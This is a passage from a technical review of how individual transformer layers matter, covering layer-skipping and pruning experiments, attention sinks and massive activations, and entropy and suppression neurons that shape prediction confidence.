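- **Resampling** adds the output that layer 0 produced on another text. The addition is then realistic by itself, but it may describe "house" while the embedding describes "cat", and the conflict between them is itself unfamiliar input.

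If rescaling or mean replacement restored performance, that would be strong evidence that the collapse comes from unfamiliar input, since neither restores any information about the text. A failure would be harder to interpret. If mean replacement failed, the later layers might depend on token-specific information, or a typical embedding plus an average addition might still be unlike anything in training. Optimal ablation would make the second explanation less likely but wouldn't rule it out.

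The corrections in the experiments described here apply to other parts of the model. The averages that rescued Llama models replaced only a few massive activations. McDougall and colleagues made a large edit to GPT-2 Small by subtracting the raw embedding right after layer 0, and the loss hardly changed. This is some evidence that not every unusual vector at that depth ruins the model. However, the subtraction may have changed the direction of the stream only slightly, if layer 0's own addition is much larger than the embedding.

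Brief fine-tuning instead leaves the input unchanged and lets the remaining layers adapt to it. Garcia removed middle layers from Qwen3-8B and then trained small low-rank updates to its attention matrices (LoRA) for 200 steps on Wikipedia text. Garcia also gave the intact model the same training as a control, because any model will improve on Wikipedia text after training on it.

| Layers removed from Qwen3-8B | Perplexity before fine-tuning | Perplexity after fine-tuning |
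|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5 | 17.3 |
| One | 24.2 | 17.6 |
| Three | 26.8 | 19.0 |

Fine-tuning repaired about 60 per cent of the damage from removing one layer and 48 per cent of the damage from removing three, measured against the control. Without that comparison, the model missing one layer would seem to have become better than the original.

These results don't carry over to layer 0, where skipping does far more damage. If fine-tuning removed half of the loss that skipping layer 0 added in GPT-2 Medium, the model's perplexity would still be about 435, compared with 19 for the intact model.

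Defenders of the lost-work explanation can use the same test. If the model still performs badly after the remaining layers are retrained on the new input, they can conclude that the missing layer did work that the others can't take over. Failure supports this conclusion only if the retraining could have succeeded. Garcia's method changed only the attention matrices, so it would have trouble rebuilding a per-token lookup that normally sits in layer 0's feed-forward step. Garcia also trained all the weights of GPT-2 Medium for 100 steps, which made both the intact model and the one without layer 5 worse.

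If retraining the remaining layers restored performance after layer 0 was removed, the result would be ambiguous, because layer 1 might have learned either to tolerate bare embeddings or to do layer 0's job. Recovery within a few steps would suggest that it had learned to tolerate them, since relearning a conversion for some 50,000 tokens should take longer. Training a new layer 0 from scratch for the same number of steps would be a useful comparison. If that restored performance much faster than retraining the other layers did, layer 0 would probably be doing something the others cannot easily do.

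Another option is to make missing layers familiar during training. Stochastic depth, known as LayerDrop in transformers, does this by skipping randomly chosen layers. If layer 0 is often skipped, later layers are trained on bare embeddings, so unfamiliar input can no longer explain a collapse. But the usual schedule for stochastic depth in image networks rarely skips the earliest blocks, and LayerSkip, a related method for language models, also uses low skipping rates for early layers. If the first layer is still indispensable after such training, the reason could be that later layers were rarely trained without it. A fair test needs a model trained with layer 0 skipped as often as the others.

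Most layers don't need this training, since Veit and colleagues' image networks tolerated deletions without stochastic depth. The ordinary dropout used to train GPT-2 sets random individual values to zero but never removes a whole layer's addition, so it didn't train GPT-2's later layers to handle bare embeddings.

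## Which early layers matter in which models, and which explanation that favours

All three explanations predict that a model will fail without layer 0, so this failure alone doesn't favour any of them. Their predictions differ for the layers just after layer 0.

On the token-identity view, layer 0 converts every token into a form the rest of the network can use, so in every model, skipping it should do far more damage than skipping layer 1 or 2. On the sink view, the damage should peak at the emergence layer, whose feed-forward step writes the massive activation, and the position of that layer varies between models. On the unfamiliar-input view, skipping a layer should do more damage the more that layer changes the residual stream, relative to the stream's size. The damage from removing several layers may not equal the sum of the damage from removing each one alone, because removing one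 layer can turn another from useful to harmful.

| Explanation | Where skipping one layer should do the most damage | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Token identity | Layer 0, in every model | A later layer that matters as much as layer 0 |
| Sinks and massive activations | The emergence layer, and any earlier layer that prepares the first token | An emergence layer that the model can do without |
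| Unfamiliar input | The layers that change the stream most for its size | Heavy damage from layers that change it little |

Models whose emergence layer lies well above layer 0 are the most useful for comparing the token-identity and sink explanations, because the two then imply that different layers matter.

### Finding the emergence layer

Papers may count layers from 0 or from 1, so their layer numbers can differ by one. Garcia counts from 0, but Shi and colleagues give 7 as the emergence layer of Qwen3-8B, which could be counted either way. To check this, we can use *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* by Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), who are separate from the two other groups led by a Sun. They number attention and feed-forward steps together from 1, so the feed-forward step of layer l, counted from 0, is step 2l + 2. In Qwen3-8B, the massive activations come from step 14 of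 72, which is the feed-forward step of layer 6 counted from 0, or layer 7 counted from 1.

Their steps 4 and 8 for Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B convert to layers 1 and 3, the same layers that Sun, Chen and colleagues found. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) also places the start in Llama2-7B after the feed-forward step of the second layer. So the 7 that Shi and colleagues give for Qwen3-8B must count from 1. The same conversion puts the emergence layer at 5 for Llama-3.1-8B and 6 for its instruction-tuned version. These two are less certain, because the number they give for Phi-3-mini fits a count from 0.

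Such numbering slips are common. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) places the super weight of Llama2-7B in the "first" feed-forward step, probably because the code labels the second layer as 1. A similar slip might explain why Shi and colleagues saw a sink in Qwen3-4B in the attention step of the emergence layer, before the feed-forward step had written the massive activation. If their attention map uses the code's numbering, its layer 7 is the layer after the emergence layer, where one would expect a sink.

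Layers below the emergence layer can also matter on the sink view. The first token can attend only to itself, so each early attention step applies the same fixed matrix to its normalized vector in every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that this turns the vector towards the one direction that the emergence layer amplifies. They tested every vocabulary token in first position in seven models, and more than 98 per cent of tokens in each model acquired a massive activation. Skipping a layer that helps turn the vector could therefore prevent the massive activation, even though that layer doesn't write it.

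### Removing layers from Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B

Garcia removed sets of layers from both models and measured perplexity on the same short Wikipedia text. The table gives the results for the early layers, with a few from the middle for comparison. The last column is the added loss, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new perplexity to the old. If the layers' effects were independent, their added losses would roughly sum.

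| Model | Layers removed | Perplexity | Rise | Added loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 12.09 | – | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 12.42 | 2.5% | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10 | 12.91 | 6.6% | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7 | 13.28 | 9.6% | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 14.88 | 23.0% | 0.21 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6 | 21.07 | 73.9% | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 2 | 63.20 | 422.8% | 1.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1, 2, 3 | 25.60 | 111.8% | 0.75 |
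| Qwen3-8B | 7, 11, 17 | 14.58 | 20.3% | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-8B | 7, 8, 11, 15, 17 | 43.59 | 259.8% | 1.28 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15, 17, 18, 19, 20 | 17.61 | 45.4% | 0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 8.31 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 9.07 | 9.2% | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 9.99 | 20.2% | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 10.31 | 24.1% | 0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3, 5 | 48.98 | 489.5% | 1.77 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3, 6, 16, 19, 29 | 20.12 | 142.1% | 0.88 |
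| Llama-3.1-8B | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 71.84 | 764.7% | 2.16 |

Neither grid includes removing layer 0, so they can't test the main prediction of the token-identity view, though they do test the other two views.

In Qwen3-8B, removing layer 6 raised perplexity about three times as much as removing layer 1 and almost eight times as much as removing layer 7. Garcia included layer 6 as an example of a layer that its neighbours can't replace, without reference to massive activations, but they emerge at that layer. This match is inferred from separate papers, none of which removed layer 6 and also checked what happened to the massive activation.

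The size of the effect fits the sink view less well. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations of Llama2-13B to zero, perplexity rose from about 5 to more than 5,000. Removing layer 6 from Qwen3-8B less than doubled its perplexity. Perhaps another layer writes a massive activation when layer 6 is missing, or Qwen3-8B depends less on massive activations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found two steps that write massive activations in the related Qwen2.5-7B, in layers 3 and 4, but they list only one in Qwen3-8B. Skipping layer 6 and recording the length of the first token's vector a few layers later would show whether another layer writes a massive activation instead.

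Garcia's replacement scores point to the same layer. Among the 35 neighbouring pairs in Qwen3-8B, three had no finite score in one direction: layers 0 and 1, layers 5 and 6, and layers 6 and 7. KL divergence is infinite when the altered model gives zero probability to a token that has a nonzero probability in the original, so these may be the most damaging replacements. But the cause could be numerical, because Garcia ran the model in a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits, and a calculation can fail in that format even if the model is not completely broken. Repeating the three replacements in 32-bit arithmetic would settle this.

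The clearest support for the unfamiliar-input view is still that removing layers 1, 2 and 3 did less damage than removing only layers 1 and 2. Defenders of the sink view could reply that all three layers, which run before layer 6, help turn the first token's vector in the right direction, and that layer 3 might turn it the wrong way without layers 1 and 2. In that case, layer 3 would still be getting unfamiliar input, but only at the first token.

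The simplest form of the unfamiliar-input view, in which damage grows with the size of the change, predicts the results poorly. Block Influence, which measures how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, was lowest for layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, and removing that layer did little damage. Layer 7 had the second-lowest score, but removing it did more damage than removing layer 10, which was not among the five lowest. That difference is too small to mean much on so short a text. Removing several layers together gave stronger evidence. Perplexity rose by 259.8 per cent without the five layers with the lowest Block Influence (7, 8, 11, 15 and 17), compared with 45.4 per cent without five layers that swap tests had marked as safe.

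Most of that damage seems to come from losing layers 7 and 8 together. Removing layers 7, 11 and 17 did only 0.19 nats of damage, and removing layers 15 and 20 together did 0.04. Layers 7 and 8 are the first two to run after the massive activation appears, so they may do something with it that the model depends on. Alternatively, each may be able to compensate for the loss of the other, so that the damage is large only when both are removed.

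In Llama-3.1-8B, removing layers 2 and 3 separately added 0.22 and 0.18 nats, or 0.40 in total. Removing both along with layer 5 added 1.77 nats, which leaves 1.37 for layer 5 and interactions among the three. If Shi and colleagues count from 1, layer 5 is this model's emergence layer. If they count from 0, the emergence layer is layer 6, but removing layers 3 and 6 along with three later layers added only 0.88 nats. The grid therefore favours layer 5, though it has no result for removing layer 5 alone.

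### Cornerstone layers

The best evidence about layer 0 and the emergence layer together comes from *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Dong and Kawaguchi, 2024). The paper uses Shapley values, a game theory method for dividing a team's result among its players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the result over every order in which the players could join the team.

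Suppose a model with two layers, A and B, answers 80 per cent of questions correctly with both layers, 75 per cent with A alone, 30 per cent with B alone and 25 per cent with neither. Layer A adds 50 points whether or not B is present, so its value is 50. Layer B adds 5 points either way, so its value is 5. The two values add up to the 55-point gain over the model with neither layer.

Zhang and colleagues treated each attention step and each feed-forward step as a separate player and used accuracy as the result. Llama-3-8B has 64 such steps, so an exact calculation would require testing 2^64 versions of the model. To reduce this to about 250, they removed at most four steps at a time, because a model missing many more already performs at chance, and they removed only consecutive steps, assuming that distant ones interact weakly.

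The paper acknowledges that these shortcuts inflate the values but maintains that their order is still right. Four consecutive steps make up at most two whole layers, so the method would also miss an effect like the one in Qwen3-8B, where removing a third layer reduced the damage.

A few early steps, which Zhang and colleagues call cornerstone layers, dominated in each of the three models. The three highest-valued steps held 29.1 per cent of the total value in Llama-3-8B and 37.0 per cent in Llama-3-70B. If all steps mattered equally, they would have held 4.7 and 1.9 per cent. The third model, Mixtral 8x7B, replaces each feed-forward step with eight smaller networks, only some of which run for each token.

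The table combines these results with the emergence layers that Oh and colleagues identified, renumbered to start from 0. Each accuracy loss is the average drop across six benchmarks, in percentage points, after removing one step.

| Model | Emergence layer | Cornerstone steps | Loss without one cornerstone step | Loss without one other step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1 | Attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 1 | 29.3 | 1.6 |
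| Llama-3-70B | 3 | Attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 3 | 36.7 | 0.9 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1 | Attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 1 | 23.5 | 1.3 |

Three of the benchmarks offer two answers per question and three mostly offer four, so guessing averages about 37.5 per cent. The Llama models usually fell to about that level without a cornerstone step, but Mixtral stayed above it on five of the six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues suggest that running only some of Mixtral's smaller networks for each token acts as regularization, which keeps the model from relying too heavily on any one layer, but they didn't test this.

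In every row, the third cornerstone step is the feed-forward step of the emergence layer. This is also an inference from two papers, since Zhang and colleagues did not examine massive activations. For Mixtral, the inference relies on their table, because their text names layer 3 instead of layer 1.

Llama-3-70B is the most informative of the three. Its fragile steps are in layers 0 and 3, with none in layers 1 or 2. A gradual decline in importance with depth wouldn't produce this gap. The token-identity view explains the fragility of layer 0 but not of layer 3. The sink view explains layer 3, but could explain layer 0 only if that layer prepares the first token. The unfamiliar-input view is compatible with both, because the emergence layer changes the first token's vector more than any other early layer does, even if it hardly changes the other tokens. An average over all tokens, such as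 Block Influence, would miss this change.

Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that cornerstone layers process the embeddings and lay the foundation for all later layers. This is close to the token-identity view. It fits layer 0 well, but is less natural for layer 3 of an 80-layer model, especially when skipping layers 1 and 2 does little harm.

In *Pruning as a Cooperative Game*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) estimated Shapley values for whole layers. They generated random sets of layers to keep and measured the perplexity of each shortened model on ten text samples. They then trained a small network to predict the result for other sets, so they didn't have to run the language model each time. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they could remove layers from anywhere in the stack.

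The study also compared the importance ranking of layers before and after removing another layer at random. Early and late layers mostly kept their ranks regardless of which layer was removed, but middle layers moved up and down a lot. This result is compatible with all three views, so it doesn't favour any of them.

Ding and colleagues compared their pruning method with others, including ShortGPT, which removes the layers with the lowest Block Influence. After ShortGPT removed nine layers, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 82 for Llama2-7B and 2,550 for Llama-3-8B. Removing the nine layers chosen by Ding and colleagues' method gave 25 and 45. Removing the layers that least change the residual stream's direction therefore preserved performance poorly, especially in Llama-3-8B. But with 12 layers removed from Llama-3-8B, Ding and colleagues' method gave a perplexity of 305, worse than the 127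 of a rival method.

### Why Llama-3-8B can't settle the question

The most evidence on both layer 0 and massive activations comes from Llama-3-8B, but its layer 0 seems to have two functions. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues eliminated the model's attention sinks by deleting what the feed-forward step of layer 0 adds at the first token. On the token-identity view, the same step converts all the other tokens. Skipping the layer removes both contributions, so both views predict the collapse that Zhang and colleagues observed.

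The two jobs may overlap. Oh and colleagues placed the start-of-text token at the beginning, middle and end of a short text, and in Llama-3-8B it acquired a massive activation in all three positions. The model therefore responds partly to which token it is, and recognizing that token could count as building its identity. Position also matters, since almost any token acquires a massive activation when it comes first.

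### Restoring one part of the missing input

To decide between the explanations, an experimenter could run the intact model on a text and save layer 0's output for every token. The experimenter would then run the model on the same text without layer 0, replacing either the first token's vector or all the others with the saved values before layer 1.

| Run | First token's vector | Other tokens' vectors | Prediction of the sink view | Prediction of the token-identity view |
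|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip layer 0 | Bare embedding | Bare embeddings | Collapse | Collapse |
| Restore only the first token | Normal | Bare embeddings | Large recovery | Collapse |
| Restore only the other tokens | Bare embedding | Normal | Collapse | Large recovery |

In a model that always begins with the start-of-text token, this token attends only to itself, so its vector after layer 0 is the same for every text. Restoring that vector would therefore provide no information about the text. If restoring it prevented the collapse, the token-identity view could not explain why the model collapses.

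If restoring the other tokens recovered the model's performance, the result would rule out the sink view as the main explanation. It wouldn't separate the other two explanations, because the saved vectors contain what layer 0 computed and are also the input that layer 1 received in training. Another run with mean replacement at the other tokens could help separate those two explanations.

If neither repair helped much, the model would need both parts. The experimenter should therefore report how much of the KL divergence each repair removes, not just whether the model recovers. The experimenter should also check that the massive activation returns when only the first token is restored. Without this check, a failed rescue would not show how much the model needs that activation.

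Llama-3-8B suits this test, even though skipping its whole layer 0 can't distinguish between the explanations, because the repairs act on different tokens within that layer. Oh and colleagues also found no massive activations at punctuation in this model. In Llama2-7B, the first full stop or line break can also have a massive activation, so the experimenter would have to restore that token along with the first token.

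Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues have nearly run the experiment in the third row of the table. Their deletion left all the other tokens intact, but it kept what layer 0's attention added at the first token. Repeating the experiment and recording the prediction loss would provide half of the test.

The same method could explain why skipping layer 6 of Qwen3-8B raises perplexity by 73.9 per cent. The test would be to skip the layer and restore only the first token's vector before layer 7. If most of the rise disappeared, the layer would matter because of the massive activation. If the rise remained, layer 6 must do something for the other tokens that its neighbours don't.

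## The view that the last layers turn features into calibrated probabilities

Layer 0 may matter because it prepares the input for later layers, but this can't explain why the last layer matters, since no layer follows it. The usual explanation is that the last few layers turn the features the model has computed from the text into a calibrated probability for every token.

Lad and colleagues make this view part of a four-stage account of the network. The first layers join word pieces, and the next ones build features, such as which meaning of a word fits its context. From about the middle, layers turn these features into candidates for the next token. The last few layers then remove candidates that no longer fit, which sharpens the prediction. The four stages are a hypothesis, their boundaries are approximate, and a layer can take part in more than one stage.

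### Features before predictions

Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked around the middle and then fell. They also used the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and unembedding to an intermediate layer's output to get a provisional prediction. The entropy of these predictions stayed high through the first half of the network and then fell steadily. So the vectors in the middle layers contained the word's meaning well before the unembedding could turn them into a confident prediction.

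Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found the same split on school science questions. Linear probes did best at 25 to 75 per cent of the network's depth. In the larger models, logit-lens answers barely improved until 40 to 60 per cent depth, then improved sharply. On Wikipedia text, the logit lens gave a perplexity above 10,000 in early layers and between 10 and 25 at the output. In several models, the steepest improvement came in the last 15 per cent of the layers.

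Late layers evidently change the vector into a form that suits the unembedding, but these results don't show how hard the change is. The logit lens predicts poorly when the content is missing or is present in different coordinates, which is why the tuned lens adds a learned translator for each layer.

### Prediction and suppression neurons

A neuron's output vector is the fixed vector that it adds to the residual stream. Multiplying this vector by the unembedding matrix gives one number per vocabulary token, which is roughly how much the neuron raises or lowers that token's logit.

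Lad and colleagues classify neurons by how the numbers in this list are distributed. In a prediction neuron, nearly all the numbers are close to zero and a few are large and positive, so the neuron promotes a small set of tokens. In a suppression neuron, the few large numbers are negative. They identify both types by high kurtosis, which means extreme values are unusually common, and distinguish them by whether the skew is positive or negative.

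Suppression can sharpen a prediction without changing the leading token's logit. Suppose three tokens have logits of 2, 1.5 and 0, so their probabilities are 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. If a suppression neuron lowers the second logit by 3, the first token's probability rises to 0.86 and the entropy falls from 0.88 to 0.48 nats.

Across the 16 models, prediction neurons began to appear around the midpoint, were most common at about 85 per cent of the depth and became rarer in the last 10 per cent, where suppression neurons outnumbered them. The logit lens prediction moved towards the final output fastest where the number of prediction neurons was increasing, but it kept moving, and in some models sped up, after that number began to fall. Lad and colleagues take this as a sign that a separate mechanism operates at the very end.

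The proportions of prediction and suppression neurons vary a lot between models. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25 per cent were suppression neurons, five to eight times the densities in GPT-2 and three to seven times those in Pythia. Phi-1, the oldest Phi model in the study, had fewer prediction neurons than its successors, and its provisional predictions approached the final one more slowly. The Phi models also differ from the others in ways unrelated to these neurons, so the comparison is only suggestive.

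This distribution fits the skipping experiments reasonably well. Prediction neurons are spread over many layers, so the model can lose one of those layers and still have plenty of neurons that promote the right token. Suppression neurons cluster in the last few layers, so losing one of those layers removes a larger share of them.

Lad and colleagues also tested whether groups of neurons predict better than single ones. Given 24 tokens of context, linear probes used the responses of 32 prediction and suppression neurons, alone and in groups, to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model. Groups of prediction neurons did better than any single neuron and sometimes better than the model's top choice.

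This supports the idea that many weak contributions add up to a prediction. But answering one yes-or-no question is easier than choosing among some 50,000 tokens, so it isn't surprising that the probe sometimes outperforms the model. The experiment also only recorded the neurons' responses, without removing any neurons to see whether the prediction got worse.

### Running late layers twice

If late layers sharpen the prediction, running them twice should sharpen it more. Lad and colleagues ran each layer twice in a row within blocks of five consecutive layers. Repeating layers 5 to 9, for example, gives the order 4-5-5-6-6-7-7-8-8-9-9-10. When the block lay in the second half of the network, the final prediction consistently had lower entropy than the unaltered model's. Repeating earlier blocks lowered entropy less.

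They also report better benchmark results when the repeated block was at 80 to 90 per cent of the depth, probably because the predictions were clearer. The evidence for this is thin, because they give no scores in the text and the plot they cite covers only Qwen models on one benchmark, HellaSwag.

The drop in entropy is better evidence, but a model that is confidently wrong also has low entropy. The results cover entropy and benchmark scores but not calibration. If a second pass makes the prediction even sharper, the intact model's prediction must normally be less sharp than its layers could make it.

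### How entropy neurons lower confidence

Sharpening alone doesn't make a good prediction, because the loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. If a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, the loss at that position is 6.9 nats. Training therefore rewards confidence only when the model is usually right. Lad and colleagues describe a general fall in the entropy of the predictions towards the end of the network, but the last layer also contains neurons that raise it.

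Two earlier studies found neurons in GPT-2's last layer that had unusually long output vectors but hardly affected any particular token's logit. One of the studies named them entropy neurons. Their length was surprising because training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which should shrink any weight that does nothing useful. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explained what these neurons do.

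In GPT-2 Small, the unembedding matrix turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank the 768 directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and found that the strength drops almost to zero at around the 755th. Roughly a dozen directions therefore have almost no direct effect on the logits.

Entropy neurons write almost entirely into these ignored directions, so they make the residual stream vector longer without changing the part that the unembedding uses. The final normalization then divides the whole vector by a number proportional to its length, which shrinks that part and all the logits by the same factor. The softmax therefore gives a flatter prediction with the tokens ranked in the same order. *INTRYGUE* (2026) compares the effect to raising the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the logits before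 they are converted into probabilities.

In this example, the useful and ignored parts are at right angles, so the total length is the square root of the sum of their squares. The neuron lengthens the ignored part from 3 to 9.17 while the useful part stays at 4, which doubles the total from 5 to 10.

| | Before the neuron responds | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the part the unembedding uses | 4 | 4 |
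| Length of the part it ignores | 3 | 9.17 |
| Total length | 5 | 10 |
| Logits | 2, 1, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 |
| Probabilities | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.83 | 1.02 |
| Loss if the first token is right (nats) | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Loss if the third token is right (nats) | 2.41 | 1.68 |

Whether the neuron helps depends on how often the model is right in such cases. If the top token is right about two thirds of the time, the first prediction is well calibrated and the neuron makes calibration worse, but if the top token is right only half the time, the second prediction is better calibrated. An entropy neuron is therefore useful only if it responds mainly when the model would otherwise be too confident.

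To check the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues set a neuron's activation to its average and measured how much the loss changed over 25,600 tokens of web text. They then repeated this with the divisor of the final normalization held at its original value, which leaves only the neuron's direct effect on the logits. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small, but they differed a lot for six entropy neurons. For some of these, the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

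In Llama2-7B, neurons of this kind changed the entropy while rarely changing the top-ranked token. Stolfo and colleagues also found them in GPT-2 Medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. The calculation that identifies prediction and suppression neurons would miss them because it multiplies the output vector by the unembedding without the normalization.

### When entropy neurons respond

Neuron 2378 in layer 11, the last layer of GPT-2 Small, is one of the model's strongest entropy neurons. When Stolfo and colleagues capped its response at the average, the loss fell slightly where the model was right but rose where it was confidently wrong. On one web page, for example, the model confidently and wrongly predicted "otherapy" after the token "Mes", and the neuron's strong response limited the loss.

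Repeated text gives a more systematic test, because a model that has already seen a passage can predict its second occurrence very confidently by copying. Stolfo and colleagues measured GPT-2 Small's predictions on 100 sequences, each made of 100 tokens of web text repeated once. Loss and entropy fell during the second copy, and the average response of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially.

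Capping neuron 2378 during the second copy at its average from the first reduced entropy by up to 70 per cent, so the neuron had been making the model much less certain. Capping some of the other entropy neurons slightly raised entropy, so those neurons had been making the model slightly more confident. They might do this by cancelling part of what is already in the ignored directions, which would shorten the vector.

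The signal seems to come from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Stolfo and colleagues disabled these heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling one in layer 5 significantly reduced the neuron's response, and disabling two more brought it close to its level in the first copy. So the last layer adjusts confidence using a signal from the middle of the network. *INTRYGUE* objects that this evidence covers only exact repeats and short repeated phrases. The evidence doesn't show whether the same thing happens when a model must reconcile a retrieved document with what it learned in training.

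### Neurons that follow word frequency

When a model is very uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to give each token a probability close to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M tends to do this. The higher the entropy of its predictions, the closer they were to the token frequencies in its training data.

They then looked for last-layer neurons that move the prediction along this line. They took the logarithm of each token's frequency and subtracted the average, which gives one number per token, positive for common tokens and negative for rare ones. Adding t times these numbers to the logits multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power t, and the softmax function then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With t = 0.5, if one token is 10,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows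 by a factor of 100.

To measure how much a neuron relies on this direction, the researchers set its activation to its average, restored the logits' original component along the frequency direction, and checked how much of the change in loss disappeared. A substantial part disappeared for a group they call token-frequency neurons. Some of these neurons affected the distance between the predicted distribution and the token-frequency distribution about as much as some entropy neurons did. The researchers also found token-frequency neurons in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B. Unlike entropy neurons, token-frequency neurons change the logits directly and can change the ranking of tokens, because they raise some logits relative to others.

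Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings the prediction closer to the token frequencies and raises its entropy, as expected. But it does so by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies, so correcting the prediction means lowering their probability.

### Removing the normalization

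If entropy neurons work only through the normalization, they should stop working in a model without it. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) built such models from pretrained GPT-2 models. They replaced one normalization at a time with a version that always divides by the same number, and fine-tuned the model between replacements, for 300 to 800 steps in total. As a control, they fine-tuned ordinary GPT-2 models by the same amount.

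| Model | Loss, original | Loss, fine-tuned with normalization | Loss, fine-tuned without normalization | Cost of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.10 | 3.01 | 3.08 | 0.067 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.81 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.66 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.56 | 2.48 | 2.51 | 0.025 |

The losses in the table are for web text like that used in fine-tuning. On a filtered version of the Pile, the models without normalization had losses 0.03 to 0.10 nats higher than the originals. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap to the control models.

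In GPT-2 Medium, the team then tested the three strongest entropy neurons by fixing each neuron's response at its average. This raised the loss for all three in the original model but had no effect in the model without normalization. That model still had the neurons in the same positions in the last layer, but lengthening the vector no longer shrank the logits. This strongly supports the proposed mechanism.

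The model without normalization was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53 nats, compared with 2.86 for the original. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident the model is and how often it is right, was 0.034, up from what was almost certainly 0.019. The paper prints the original model's error as 0.0019, but gives a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020. Baroni and colleagues think the disabled neurons explain only part of the increase, since other parts of the network may also have become worse at handling uncertainty. They tested only entropy neurons, not token-frequency neurons.

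Removing normalization had a more dramatic effect on GPT-2 XL. On the unfiltered Pile, the version without it had an average loss of 130 nats, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Baroni and colleagues trace the high average to a very small number of sequences on which the model was extremely overconfident. Ordinary normalization limits how large the logits can get by keeping the vector that reaches the unembedding at about the same length, and replacing normalization with a fixed divisor removes that limit.

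### Calibration does not always peak at the output

Training a model to follow instructions often changes how confident it is, and instruction-tuned models tend to be more overconfident than their base models. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) conclude that entropy neurons can't explain this change. They compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. In each last layer, they took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten with the most even effect on the logits. The base and post-trained versions shared most of these neurons, and the shared ones had very similar weights.

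That conclusion goes further than a comparison of weights allows, because a neuron with unchanged weights can still respond differently if the earlier layers send it different input. In the fine-tuned controls of Baroni and colleagues, the top three entropy neurons were the same as in the original GPT-2 Medium, but setting them to their averages mattered much less after only 500 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. Du and colleagues showed that post-training leaves the neurons themselves largely unchanged. Ruling out a change in how the model uses them would require repeating the ablations on the model both before and after post-training.

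If the last layers calibrate predictions, the best-calibrated predictions should come from the end of the network. *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief* (2025) supports this for Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on school maths problems. Its method estimates confidence from the vectors of several layers, and it worked best when it used the last few.

The last layers don't improve calibration in every language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that calibration improved steadily with depth in English. In many other languages, it was best from about layer 24 of Llama 3's 32 layers, or layer 26 in the multilingual model Aya, and then got worse towards the output. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.1 70B and across eight model families. A plausible reason is that the last layers learn to adjust confidence mainly on the language that dominates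 the training data.

### Could losing this work break a model?

Swapping the last two layers of Pythia models made their predictions nearly flat, whereas losing entropy neurons should make a model too confident, so that loss alone can't explain the flattening. Instead, an entropy neuron might respond far too strongly to unfamiliar input and flatten the predictions. This would raise KL divergence but leave the ranking of tokens intact, so counting how often the top token stays the same after the swap would test the idea.

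Losing suppression neurons would flatten the prediction, the reverse of the effect in the three-token example. But a swap still runs these neurons, one place early, so if they failed, it would have to be because their input had changed.

The small size of the effect is another difficulty for this view. In GPT-2 models without working normalization, loss on ordinary text rose by at most about a tenth of a nat, even though the entropy neurons no longer worked. Fine-tuning may have let other parts of the model compensate, so sudden removal could raise the loss more. Even so, such a small increase makes it hard to attribute a catastrophic failure to lost confidence control. If the last layer is essential in some models because of its own computation, token selection and suppression are better explanations.

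Lad and colleagues found that running an attention step one place out of order changed its output more and more through the second half of Pythia 1.4B, whereas late attention steps in GPT-2 XL became more interchangeable. They suggest that GPT-2 XL, with twice as many layers for about the same number of parameters, can refine its predictions more gradually and with more redundancy. That would make each of its late layers easier to do without.

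### How massive activations fade

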